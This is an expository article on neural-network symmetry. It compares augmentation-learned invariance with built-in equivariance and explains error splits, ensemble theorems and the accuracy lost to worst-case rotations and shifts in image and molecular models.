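# Where learned invariance fails and built-in equivariance holds: chosen rotations, unseen poses and larger systems

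## What is the difference between learning a symmetry and building it in?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match known answers on a collection of examples. In many tasks, the answers have a symmetry that is known before training starts. A slightly rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule rotates, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An engineer can try to teach the network such a symmetry by training it on many rotated copies of the data, or build the symmetry in by choosing an architecture (the fixed rule for combining inputs and weights) that respects it whatever values the weights take.

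### Groups, orbits and two formulas

A square picture can be turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Any two of these turns in succession give the same result as one of the four, each turn can be undone by one of the four, and the 0° turn changes nothing. A set of transformations with these properties is a *group*. This group is called C₄, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses it as a running example. The rotations of a molecule in three dimensions also form a group, SO(3), which is infinite because an angle can take any value. Shifts of a picture form another group.

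Write $x$ for an input, $g$ for a transformation in the group $G$, and $gx$ for the transformed input. The *orbit* of $x$ is the set of everything the group can turn it into:

$$Gx = \{\, gx : g \in G \,\}.$$

The orbit of the Mona Lisa under C₄ consists of the painting and its copies rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. The orbit of a molecule under SO(3) contains every orientation the molecule can have.

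A function $f$ is *invariant* if its output is the same across each orbit:

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } g.$$

This suits a classifier, which should give one label to all the copies of a picture, and it suits a model of a molecule's energy. It does not suit forces. Suppose the force on some atom is an arrow of length 2 pointing right, with coordinates (2, 0), and someone turns the molecule a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The correct force is now (0, 2). A model that still returned (2, 0) would be wrong. Forces call for *equivariance*, where the output transforms to match the input:

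$$f(gx) = g\,f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } g.$$

The $g$ on the right acts on outputs, and its effect depends on the kind of output. It rotates a force but leaves an energy unchanged. Invariance is therefore the special case of equivariance in which the transformation does nothing to the output, as Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. They also explain why invariance too early in a network is usually undesirable. If the early layers discard all information about pose, later layers cannot check whether the parts of an object are arranged correctly. The usual design keeps the layers equivariant and makes only the last step invariant.

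### Learning the symmetry from transformed copies

*Augmentation* is training on randomly transformed copies of the data. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, write out the procedure. At each step the training program picks a small batch of examples and draws a fresh random transformation $g_i$ for each one. It applies the transformation, keeps the label (or, for forces, rotates the target as well), and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Then it moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the transformed batch. Over many steps this amounts to minimising an average over both the $n$ examples and the group:

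$$\bar L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(g x_i),\, y_i\big) \,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer for $x_i$, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over random transformations, normally with every orientation equally likely. The method rests on an assumption about the data, which Chen and colleagues make explicit: a transformed example must be about as probable as the original. A rotated bird should still be a plausible picture of a bird.

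Augmentation is popular because it needs only a way to generate transformed copies and leaves the architecture unchanged. Because the symmetry isn't built into the architecture, the resulting *learned invariance* is approximate. If training passes over each picture a hundred times, the network trains on a hundred of that picture's infinitely many orientations. Training also minimizes the average loss, which can still be very high for a few poses. Adversarial training instead uses the worst pose found for each example, which takes more computation. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) hold that neither method can yield a provable invariance. Both constrain the network's outputs on transformed training examples, while invariance must hold for all inputs.

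### Building the symmetry in

Gandikota and colleagues call a network invariant only if transforming the input leaves its output unchanged for every input, every transformation and every value of the weights. The last condition separates building in a symmetry from learning it, because *built-in equivariance* holds before and after training, even if the training goes badly.

A small example shows how that can be. Put three atoms at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The squared distances between them are 9, 16 and 25. Let a network compute the molecule's energy as

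$$E = \varphi(9) + \varphi(16) + \varphi(25),$$

where $\varphi$ is any function at all, with any weights. Turn the molecule a quarter-turn and the atoms move to (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0), but the squared distances are still 9, 16 and 25, so $E$ cannot change. In general, a rotation $Q$ followed by a shift $t$ moves an atom from $x_i$ to $Qx_i + t$. The shift cancels when one position is subtracted from another, and a rotation does not alter the length of what remains:

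$$\|(Qx_i + t) - (Qx_j + t)\|^2 = \|Q(x_i - x_j)\|^2 = \|x_i - x_j\|^2.$$

A network that reads the raw coordinates can give a different output after the quarter-turn, because the turn changes the coordinates that its first layer multiplies by weights.

*E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling, 2021) extends the idea from energies to arrows and positions. Each layer updates an atom's position by adding up the arrows that join it to the other atoms, each multiplied by a number. The network computes those numbers from distances, so they don't change when the molecule rotates. The arrows rotate with the molecule, so the weighted sum does too. Stacking layers preserves this property because each layer's output positions also rotate with the molecule. Mirror images have identical distances, so an energy computed from distances alone is the same for a left-handed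 molecule and its right-handed twin. This is physically correct for energies but would be a defect in a task where handedness matters.

Image networks have used the same trick for decades, with shifts in place of rotations. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the picture and applies the same weights at every position, a practice known as weight sharing. If $u$ is the image and $\psi$ the filter, the output at position $p$ is $\sum_q u(q)\,\psi(q-p)$. Shift the image by $t$ and the output becomes

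$$\sum_q u(q-t)\,\psi(q-p) = \sum_q u(q)\,\psi\big(q-(p-t)\big),$$

which is the old output, moved by $t$. Cohen and Welling give this derivation and then show that it fails for rotation: turning the picture and then filtering gives the same result as filtering the original with a filter turned the other way and then turning the output. Equivariance would require the same result with the filter left as it was, and only a filter that looks the same when turned gives that for every picture. Their remedy is to apply every filter in all four orientations and keep track of which is which. The guarantee therefore covers the group that the designer chose and no other, and an ordinary convolutional network has no built-in protection against rotation.

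Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, explain that a built-in symmetry holds for every input and every transformation, while for a learned one an experimenter can only measure the remaining error on stated data and transformations. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) describes a test for models that predict energies and forces from atomic positions. The test rotates a cluster of atoms at random and checks whether the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with the cluster. It needs no laboratory data or quantum calculation, since the correct discrepancy is exactly zero. The discrepancy is at the level of the computer's rounding error for equivariant architectures, but above it for models that learned orientation from augmented data. The size of a learned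 model's error on familiar poses has to be measured, and *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) offers a way to separate this error from the rest of the model's loss. Built-in symmetry can also be inexact in practice, for instance because an image made of square pixels has no exact 30° rotation.

### The error is constant on an orbit

The practical value of an exact symmetry lies in what it implies for errors. Let $y(x)$ be the true label of $x$, and suppose that the label does not change under the group, so $y(gx) = y(x)$. For an exactly invariant model,

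$$\ell\big(f(gx),\, y(gx)\big) = \ell\big(f(x),\, y(gx)\big) \quad \text{(the model is invariant)}$$
$$= \ell\big(f(x),\, y(x)\big) \quad \text{(so is the label).}$$

When the symmetry is built in, the error at any pose equals the error at the original pose. This also holds for forces, because the predicted and true forces rotate together, so the difference between them rotates too and keeps the same length.

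So testing such a model at one pose tests it at all of them. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) proves a version of this for world models, which predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. The proof does not depend on the weights, so the result applies to untrained models as well as trained ones. As Wang notes, equal error across the group does not make a model accurate. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is invariant, and its error is constant on every orbit. In one of Wang's three-dimensional tasks, the equivariant model had a relative error of about 0.43 at every orientation, where 1 means no better than predicting that nothing will change.

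The argument also requires the task itself to have the symmetry. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so the correct label changes and the second line of the derivation fails. An exactly invariant classifier gives both images the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

A network without built-in equivariance might, by luck, have constant error on orbits for a single target. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a model whose error is constant on orbits for every possible equivariant target must itself be equivariant. If the error is the same at $x$ and $gx$ for every such target, then the model's prediction at $x$ and its prediction at $gx$, transformed back, are equally far from every point in the output space, so they must be the same point.

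### Random accuracy and worst-case accuracy

For a network with merely learned invariance the error varies along the orbit, and one number no longer describes it. Let $S$ be the set of allowed transformations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width or height, so that a person would see little difference. (Such a set is only part of a group, since two turns of 30° make one of 60°.)

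*Random accuracy* is the accuracy when the transformation is drawn at random from $S$:

$$A_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{g \in S}\big[\, f(g x_i) = y_i \,\big].$$

It is the average loss from the section on augmentation in another guise. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the poses come from $S$, then random accuracy is one minus the average loss. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed transformation:

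$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{g \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(g x_i) = y_i \,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For each input, random accuracy takes the average of a list of zeros and ones, and worst-case accuracy takes the smallest entry. The smallest entry of a list never exceeds its average, so $A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{random}}$ always.

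Random accuracy and worst-case accuracy are equal when each input is classified correctly at every pose or at none, as with an exactly invariant classifier. Otherwise they can differ greatly. A classifier that got every test picture right at 356 of the 360 whole-degree rotations and wrong at the other four would have a random accuracy of 98.9% and a worst-case accuracy of zero. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, found gaps of tens of percentage points on ordinary photographs, even after augmentation.

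Worst-case accuracy is also harder to measure than random accuracy, because it requires a search over poses rather than just a sample. Engstrom and colleagues searched a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 poses per picture. A finer grid might find failures that this one misses, so the worst-case accuracy from a finite search is an upper limit on the true value.

### Three situations in which the routes part

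A learned symmetry can look as good as a built-in one when results are averaged over familiar poses. The difference is clearest for chosen rotations, unseen poses and larger systems.

Someone may choose the pose to cause an error. Engstrom and colleagues treat this as maximising the network's loss on a given picture over all allowed angles and shifts. Someone can search for such a pose without knowing the network's internals, by trying poses and checking its answers. The relevant measure is worst-case accuracy.

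An *unseen orientation* is a pose that training never covered. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture from only a few. They recreated the situation with handwritten digits, including nine of the ten digits at every rotation but omitting the upright pose of the tenth. A network that had learned rotation from the nine could apply it to the tenth. An architecture with those rotations built in has the same error at the missing pose as at the others.

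The system may also be larger than anything in the training data, which is common in chemistry, where reference calculations are feasible only for small numbers of atoms. One simple case of this *size extrapolation* has an exact rule. Hänseroth and Dreßler note that if a crystal cell is repeated $n$ times, the energy must be $n$ times as large and the forces must repeat. A model that adds up one contribution per atom, each computed from neighbours within a fixed radius, obeys this rule by construction, but a model in which every atom exchanges information with every other may not. The rotation rule is the same at every size, so a network that takes only distances as input obeys it for ten atoms or ten thousand. A network that learned rotation symmetry from ten-atom examples has no such guarantee for a rotated system of ten thousand.

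## How close to symmetric does augmentation make a network on the poses it was trained on?

On average, augmentation makes a network very close to symmetric on familiar poses, so some large models do without built-in equivariance. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, cite AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and their complexes and relaxed the strict equivariance of earlier versions. Speed is a large part of the appeal. According to Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, architectures with built-in 3D-rotational equivariance can run 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because their code is less optimised. With the same computer time, a slightly asymmetric network may therefore end up more accurate than an exactly symmetric one.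 This depends on how much of its error comes from the asymmetry, which Shen and colleagues found a way to measure.

### Splitting the error in two

Take a model that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms. Rotate the molecule by a random rotation $g$, run the model, and rotate the predicted forces back:

$$Z_g(x) = g^{-1} f(gx).$$

The result is a prediction in the molecule's original frame, so predictions made at different orientations can be compared directly. If the model is exactly equivariant, $Z_g(x)$ is the same for every $g$; otherwise it varies around its average over all rotations, $\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_g[Z_g(x)]$.

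Let $y$ be the correct answer. The squared error at one orientation expands to

$$\|Z_g - y\|^2 = \|\mu - y\|^2 + 2\,(Z_g - \mu)\cdot(\mu - y) + \|Z_g - \mu\|^2.$$

Averaging over rotations removes the middle term, because $Z_g - \mu$ averages to zero and $\mu - y$ does not depend on $g$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_g\|Z_g - y\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\mu - y\|^2}_{\text{error of the averaged prediction}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\|Z_g - \mu\|^2}_{\text{equivariance error}}.$$

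The left side is the ordinary loss under augmentation, because rotating a prediction and its target together leaves the distance between them unchanged. The last term is a variance that is zero only for an exactly equivariant model.

Suppose the true force along some axis is 10, and a model's predictions at four orientations, rotated back to the original frame, are 11, 13, 11 and 13. The squared errors are 1, 9, 1 and 9, which average 5. The mean prediction is 12, so its squared error is 4, and the variance around it is 1. That variance is the equivariance error, so it accounts for a fifth of the loss. Averaging the model's outputs over all rotations would remove that fifth, though averaging has its own drawbacks.

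Shen and colleagues extend the split to any non-negative convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used for classifiers, by defining the equivariance part as the total loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction. The measurement takes little compute, since five to ten random rotations per molecule gave a stable estimate. In one test with ten rotations, the standard error was about 0.15 percentage points on a share of 4%.

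### Three molecular tasks

The first test trained EScAIP, a network with 6 million weights, to predict quantum-mechanically calculated forces in small molecules, using 950,000 examples. Equivariance error fell to 0.1% of the held-out loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. With 500 molecules, shown one at a time, the drop came in the fourth pass, so it depends on the number of steps rather than the number of distinct examples.

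EScAIP is a favourable case because its internal features, by design, do not change under rotation. Only the last layer can break the symmetry, because it uses separate weights for the x, y and z components of each force. If those three sets of weights were identical, the model would be exactly equivariant.

Proteína and VoxMol are much further from built-in equivariance. Proteína generates protein backbones by starting from random noise and moving the atoms along a predicted velocity as time $t$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished structure). After a million steps of training on 225,000 protein structures, equivariance error made up 0.04% of the loss at $t = 0$, 3% at $t = 0.99$ and about 6% at $t = 0.90$, the worst of the times tested. An earlier measurement, which did not express the variance as a share of the loss, had found the worst error at $t = 0.5$. Shen and colleagues attribute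 the difference to the older measure not separating symmetry from the task getting easier as $t$ approaches 1.

VoxMol removes noise from molecules represented as densities on a cubic grid, and its augmentation uses quarter-turns that map the grid onto itself. The equivariance error's share of the total error fell from 80% to about 2% within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, then rose to between 5% and 10% by step 50,000. It rose because the equivariance error levelled off while the rest of the error kept falling as the model got better at its main task. The same thing happened more mildly in EScAIP, where the share went from 0.1% to 0.3% in the default run. The paper's headline figure of 2% or less therefore describes the early drop.

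Shen and colleagues attribute the speed at which networks learn the symmetry to the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the flat ones. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, measures this imbalance. After 500 steps, the condition number for a subset of the weights was about $10^9$ for the main error and $10^6$ for the equivariance error in EScAIP, $2 \times 10^{10}$ and $10^8$ in Proteína, and $5 \times 10^9$ and $6 \times 10^8$ in VoxMol. The equivariance error had the lower condition number in all three, which makes symmetry easier to learn than the main task.

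Very small training sets are the exception. With 500 or 5,000 molecules, EScAIP's equivariance error still dropped early but then rose for the rest of training, apparently a form of overfitting, whereas with larger sets it kept shrinking. Training data can also contain some of the rotated examples that augmentation would add. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports that the equivariance error of convolutional networks trained on turbulent flow fell as the number of samples grew, with or without augmentation. The effect was stronger for flow in the middle of a channel than near a wall, which makes sense because a wall singles out a direction.

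### From a share of the loss to the size of an error

These percentages are shares of squared error, so they make the equivariance error look smaller than it is. Its typical size relative to the total error is the square root of the share. A 0.1% share means a root-mean-square equivariance error of $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3\%$ of the model's total root-mean-square error. A 2% share becomes 14%, and Proteína's 6% becomes 24%. If a force model is typically off by 20 units, a 2% share means its predictions vary with orientation by about 2.8 units.

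Domina and colleagues report unsquared ratios for PET, an unconstrained transformer that predicts energies, forces and stresses for molecules and materials. They trained it with random rotations. The median ratio of equivariance error to absolute error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses. The network outputs these forces and stresses directly, whereas forces computed as derivatives of the energy inherit its symmetry. Squaring the ratios gives very roughly 1%, 10% and 7%, which puts PET's directly predicted forces at the upper end of what Shen and colleagues found. In squared terms, that is still a minor part of the total error, though an equivariance error about a third the size of the typical force error is hard to call negligible.

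The same family of models looks much worse when measured against exact symmetry instead of against the model's own error. Hänseroth and Dreßler ran their rotation test on 64 pretrained models and scored each deviation $d$ as $\exp(-d/\lambda)$, with a tolerance $\lambda$ of $10^{-3}$. Most architectures with built-in rotational equivariance scored above 0.98, while PET, ORB and AllScAIP, which learn the symmetry, scored 0.000. A deviation of about 7.6 tolerances is already enough to round the score down to 0.000, so the asymmetry of these three models is far above rounding error but may still be small compared with their other errors.

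These figures are all averages or medians, so they don't limit the error on the worst molecule or at the worst rotation. Suppose a model's predictions agreed across orientations except at one in every 100,000 combinations of molecule and rotation. A 0.1% share would then allow the deviation at each of those combinations to be ten times the model's typical error, since $0.001 / 0.00001 = 100$ and the square root of 100 is 10. A test with ten random rotations of each of 1,000 molecules would include none of these combinations about nine times in ten.

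Orientation errors do cluster in practice. Domina and colleagues examined PoLAr-MAE, a network that labels each point on a particle's track in a neutrino detector as one of four types. It too was trained on random rotations. Most of its labels stayed the same when the event was rotated, but on a few track segments they changed with its orientation. These were mostly places where the classification was already unreliable, which is somewhat reassuring for users who can tell which outputs are doubtful.

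Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, prove that achieving a low average error can take far fewer transformations than achieving exact symmetry. They study classical estimators that fit a function from a family with $r$ dimensions, of which $r_{\text{inv}}$ are invariant under the group. Augmenting with a random subset of about $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ transformations gives the same rate of error as using the whole group, up to constant factors. If a tenth of the dimensions are invariant, that is on the order of ten transformations, however large the group. But when the family is rich enough, no strict subset gives exact invariance. Neural networks are more complicated than these estimators, so the theorem does not transfer directly, but it is consistent with the results for the molecular models.

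### Averages over many networks

Averaging over enough networks trained with augmentation can nevertheless give exact symmetry. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) study deep ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. They prove that the ensemble is exactly equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide and the training set contains every transformed copy of every example.

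In the infinite-width limit, the ensemble's output at $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x_i)$, which measures how much a training step on example $x_i$ moves the output at $x$. Applying the same rotation $g$ to both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so $\Theta(gx, gx_i) = \Theta(x, x_i)$. Rotating $x$ therefore has the same effect as rotating the whole training set the other way. But the training set already contains every rotated copy of each example with the same label, so rotating it only changes the order of the examples, which doesn't affect the sum. The output at $gx$ therefore equals the output at $x$, which makes the ensemble invariant.

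This argument does not require $x$ to resemble the training data. It also holds throughout training, including at the start, when the networks have learned nothing.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed the need for infinite width. Their proof follows the weights instead of the kernel. Cohen and Welling's rule for a rotated picture and a single filter extends to a whole convolutional network. Writing $\Phi_A$ for the network with weights $A$, and $g^{-1}A$ for the same weights with every filter turned the other way,

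$$\Phi_A(gx) = g\,\Phi_{g^{-1}A}(x).$$

If the initial weights come from a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, then a set of filters and its rotated copy are equally likely. Under augmentation they also have the same loss, so training moves the rotated copy along the rotated path. The two remain equally likely at every step, and averaging over all networks cancels their orientation errors:

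$$\mathbb{E}_A[\Phi_A(gx)] = g\,\mathbb{E}_A[\Phi_{g^{-1}A}(x)] = g\,\mathbb{E}_A[\Phi_A(x)].$$

Again, $x$ can be any input. The theorem covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation, and infinite groups such as SO(3). It requires that the architecture not be biased against the symmetry. A square filter meets this condition because turning it gives another square filter, but a filter restricted to a lopsided pattern of cells does not.

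These theorems average over a distribution of networks, but a deployed model is usually a single network, and the theorems don't limit how far one network can be from symmetric. Gerken and Kessel trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid is rotated by a quarter-turn, and included all four orientations in training. They then tested the networks on grids filled with random numbers far larger than the training values of +1 and −1. The mean prediction of large ensembles of wide networks varied across the four orientations by about 0.8% of a typical energy, while the predictions of individual networks varied by 82%.

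The gap is smaller on images but still visible. The same authors trained networks on pictures of clothing at four orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer for 3.85 of a digit's four orientations, compared with 3.41 for single augmented networks and 4 for a network with built-in equivariance.

Even an ensemble only partly meets the theorems' conditions, which require averaging over all possible starting weights. With finitely many networks, the remaining error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Nordenfors and Flinth trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on digits with random quarter-turns. On average, the ensemble gave the same prediction in 3.97 of four orientations for digits and 3.89 for greyscale photographs, which it had not trained on. Nordenfors and Flinth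 attribute the shortfall mainly to the ensemble's finite size. With asymmetric filters, the figure for photographs fell to 3.66.

Gerken and Kessel's theorem also assumes a fixed training set that contains complete orbits. No finite training set can contain the complete orbits of a continuous group, and drawing fresh random rotations at each step means the set is no longer fixed. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) describes a related method that takes less compute than an ensemble, averaging the weights that one network passes through near the end of a single augmented run. Its theory predicts that averaging makes the network more equivariant, and experiments on five image datasets with seven kinds of model confirm this, though the symmetry is still not exact.

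### Right answers without an invariant network

A network that answers correctly at every trained pose may still treat those poses as separate cases. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, tested for this in small fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90°. They left out the digit 9 to avoid confusion with 6. Besides accuracy, they measured how much the network's raw scores changed when the digit was rotated (the logit error) and whether the network relied on the same strokes at each orientation. To check the strokes, they computed a saliency map of the rotated digit, which marks the pixels that most influence the output. They then rotated the map back to the original pose and compared it with the map of the unrotated digit. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match.

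| Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation plus a penalty on the logit error | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The augmented network is nearly as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, but it is hardly invariant by the other two measures. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned a separate set of features for each orientation. The training loss did not require different orientations of one digit to have similar representations in the last hidden layer, as long as they all fell on the correct side of the class boundary.

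Moskalev and colleagues blended the digits step by step into pictures of clothing, keeping the same four rotations. The augmented network's invariance deteriorated rapidly even at a slight blend, while the network with built-in invariance kept it throughout. An augmented network can therefore lose its symmetry even at the poses it was trained on if the objects are unfamiliar. The spin-grid experiment supports the same conclusion. However, both experiments used small fully connected networks, and the digit networks had only 10,000 training images, so large modern models may lose invariance at a different rate.

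The penalty made the network nearly invariant, even under the blend, but lowered accuracy by about six points compared with augmentation alone. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalised networks becoming less sensitive to changes of every kind, including the ones that distinguish one digit from another.

In measurements from 2026, symmetry was also much weaker inside augmented networks than at their outputs. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) score each layer from 0 to 1 for equivariance and invariance. The equivariance score is high if a linear map can recover the layer's response to a transformed image from its response to the original, and the invariance score is high if the two responses line up without a map. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on photographs with rotations of up to 15° and small shifts and changes of scale, and tested it on the same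 range. Augmentation raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41, which are still well short of 1. The scores detect only linear relations, so they may understate the network's symmetry.

In PET, a significant share of the last hidden layer's components transformed wrongly for the quantity being predicted, and the final linear layer filtered them out. Domina and colleagues refitted that final layer with a penalty on equivariance error. For most outputs the refit reduced this error only modestly, which suggests that augmentation had already removed most of it. For stress, which the network began to learn late in training, the refit could halve the equivariance error while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

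They also gave PET a harder target, a component of the electron density that varies very rapidly with angle. Over 2,000 passes through the data, the standard network failed to learn it and ended up predicting values near zero. Its equivariance error still fell, because a prediction of zero is the same at every orientation. The network began to learn the target only when they gave it more finely resolved angular information about each pair of neighbouring atoms.

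## How much accuracy does a deliberately chosen rotation or shift cost?

Engstrom and colleagues published the original measurement in 2017 and revised it in 2019. They tested standard classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). For each test picture, they searched rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet) for a pose that made the classifier wrong. They filled the gaps left by rotating or shifting with black pixels. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 26.0% on MNIST, from 92.6% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.0% to 31.4% on ImageNet.

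Those classifiers had not trained on rotated pictures, so unfamiliar poses explain much of their loss of accuracy. Augmenting the training data over the same range of poses makes them familiar, so any remaining loss needs another explanation. Augmentation greatly raised accuracy under the search on MNIST, to 95.8%, and on CIFAR-10, to 58.9%. On ImageNet it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 32.9%, and accuracy on unchanged pictures fell by ten points.

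### The measured loss depends on the search

Engstrom and colleagues searched for bad poses in three ways. Gradient search starts from a random pose and takes 200 steps. At each step, it computes how small changes in angle and shift would affect the loss, then moves in the direction that raises it. Worst-of-10 search draws ten random poses and keeps the one with the highest loss. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of shift and angle in its grid. Gradient search requires access to the network's weights, while the other two need only its outputs.

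These are the results for the augmented networks, as percentages of test pictures classified correctly:

| Dataset | Unchanged | One random pose | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

The grid search halves the ImageNet network's accuracy, but an engineer who ran only the gradient search would have concluded that a chosen pose does not reduce it. On the CIFAR-10 network without rotation augmentation, the gradient search reduced accuracy even less than a single random pose did, to 62.7% compared with 60.9%.

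Gradients do badly here because of the shape of the loss. For a fixed picture, the loss depends only on the angle and the two shifts, and when Engstrom and colleagues plotted it they found many low peaks, with large flat regions on MNIST. Suppose a photograph's loss has a low peak at 8°, where the network still gives the right label, and a high one at −20°, where it doesn't. A gradient search that starts at 5° climbs to 8° and stays there, because every small step away lowers the loss. The angles that fool a network also lie in scattered patches, so testing only the two ends of the range would miss many of them.

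By contrast, gradient methods reliably find high losses when attacks change individual pixels slightly. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that low peaks in the loss are such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because these have so few parameters. But having few parameters also makes exhaustive search practical, which it would not be over thousands of pixel values.

A grid can miss failures between its points. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared the 775 poses with a finer grid of 7,500 on nine combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.5 points lower on the finer grid. The 775-pose accuracies are therefore slightly too high, but a finer search would not change the overall result.

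Lost image content does not explain the failures either. Rotating and shifting a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The augmented networks scored 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.5% on ImageNet under the grid search, much as before. Combining rotations and shifts did more harm than either alone. On CIFAR-10, the augmented network scored 76.3% under the worst rotation, 79.0% under the worst shift and 58.9% under the worst combination.

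### Failures cluster on certain images

With 775 attempts per picture, one might expect a search to succeed by sheer persistence. A random pose fooled the augmented CIFAR-10 network 9.1% of the time. If every pose of every picture failed independently at that rate, the share of pictures that survived $k$ poses would be

$$(1 - 0.091)^k,$$

which for $k = 775$ is about $10^{-32}$. No picture would survive, yet 58.9% did. On MNIST the same calculation predicts 0.6%, and the measured figure was 95.8%.

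Ten random poses test independence better than the grid does, because the poses for each picture are drawn independently. Neighbouring grid angles are only 2° apart, and nearly identical pictures tend to be misclassified together. If all pictures were equally likely to be misclassified at a random pose, 38.6% would be classified correctly at all ten poses on CIFAR-10, 2.3% on ImageNet and 93.7% on MNIST. The measured shares were 79.9%, 50.6% and 98.3%.

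Only differences between pictures can produce this excess. Let $q_i$ be the share of poses at which picture $i$ fails. The expected share of survivors is the average of $(1-q_i)^{10}$ over the pictures, and

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-q_i)^{10} \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i\Big)^{10},$$

with equality only when every $q_i$ is the same. Most pictures must therefore fail at few poses or none, while a minority fail at many.

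The CIFAR-10 figures give a rough idea of that minority. On the grid, 41.1% of pictures failed at one or more poses. If the average failure rate on the grid is also about 9.1%, those pictures failed at about 22% of their poses on average, though some failed at far fewer. A picture that fails at 50 of the 775 poses passes all ten random draws about half the time, which is how the full grid could reveal failures in another 21% of pictures that worst-of-10 search missed.

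*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports that a molecular model that learns rotational symmetry from data was most sensitive to orientation where its predictions were already weak, as with the particle tracks in the neutrino detector. The test placed each molecule in 24 random orientations and scored how well the predicted infrared and Raman spectra matched reference calculations. For poorly predicted spectra, the median gap in score between the best and worst orientations was 0.018 (infrared) and 0.025 (Raman). For well-predicted spectra, it was 0.001.

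Because errors cluster in a fragile minority of pictures, a user can also test a picture by running the network on a handful of random poses. If the answer changes, the picture probably belongs to that minority. A stable answer is weaker evidence that the picture is safe, because a deliberate search needs to find only one bad pose.

### Training on the worst pose

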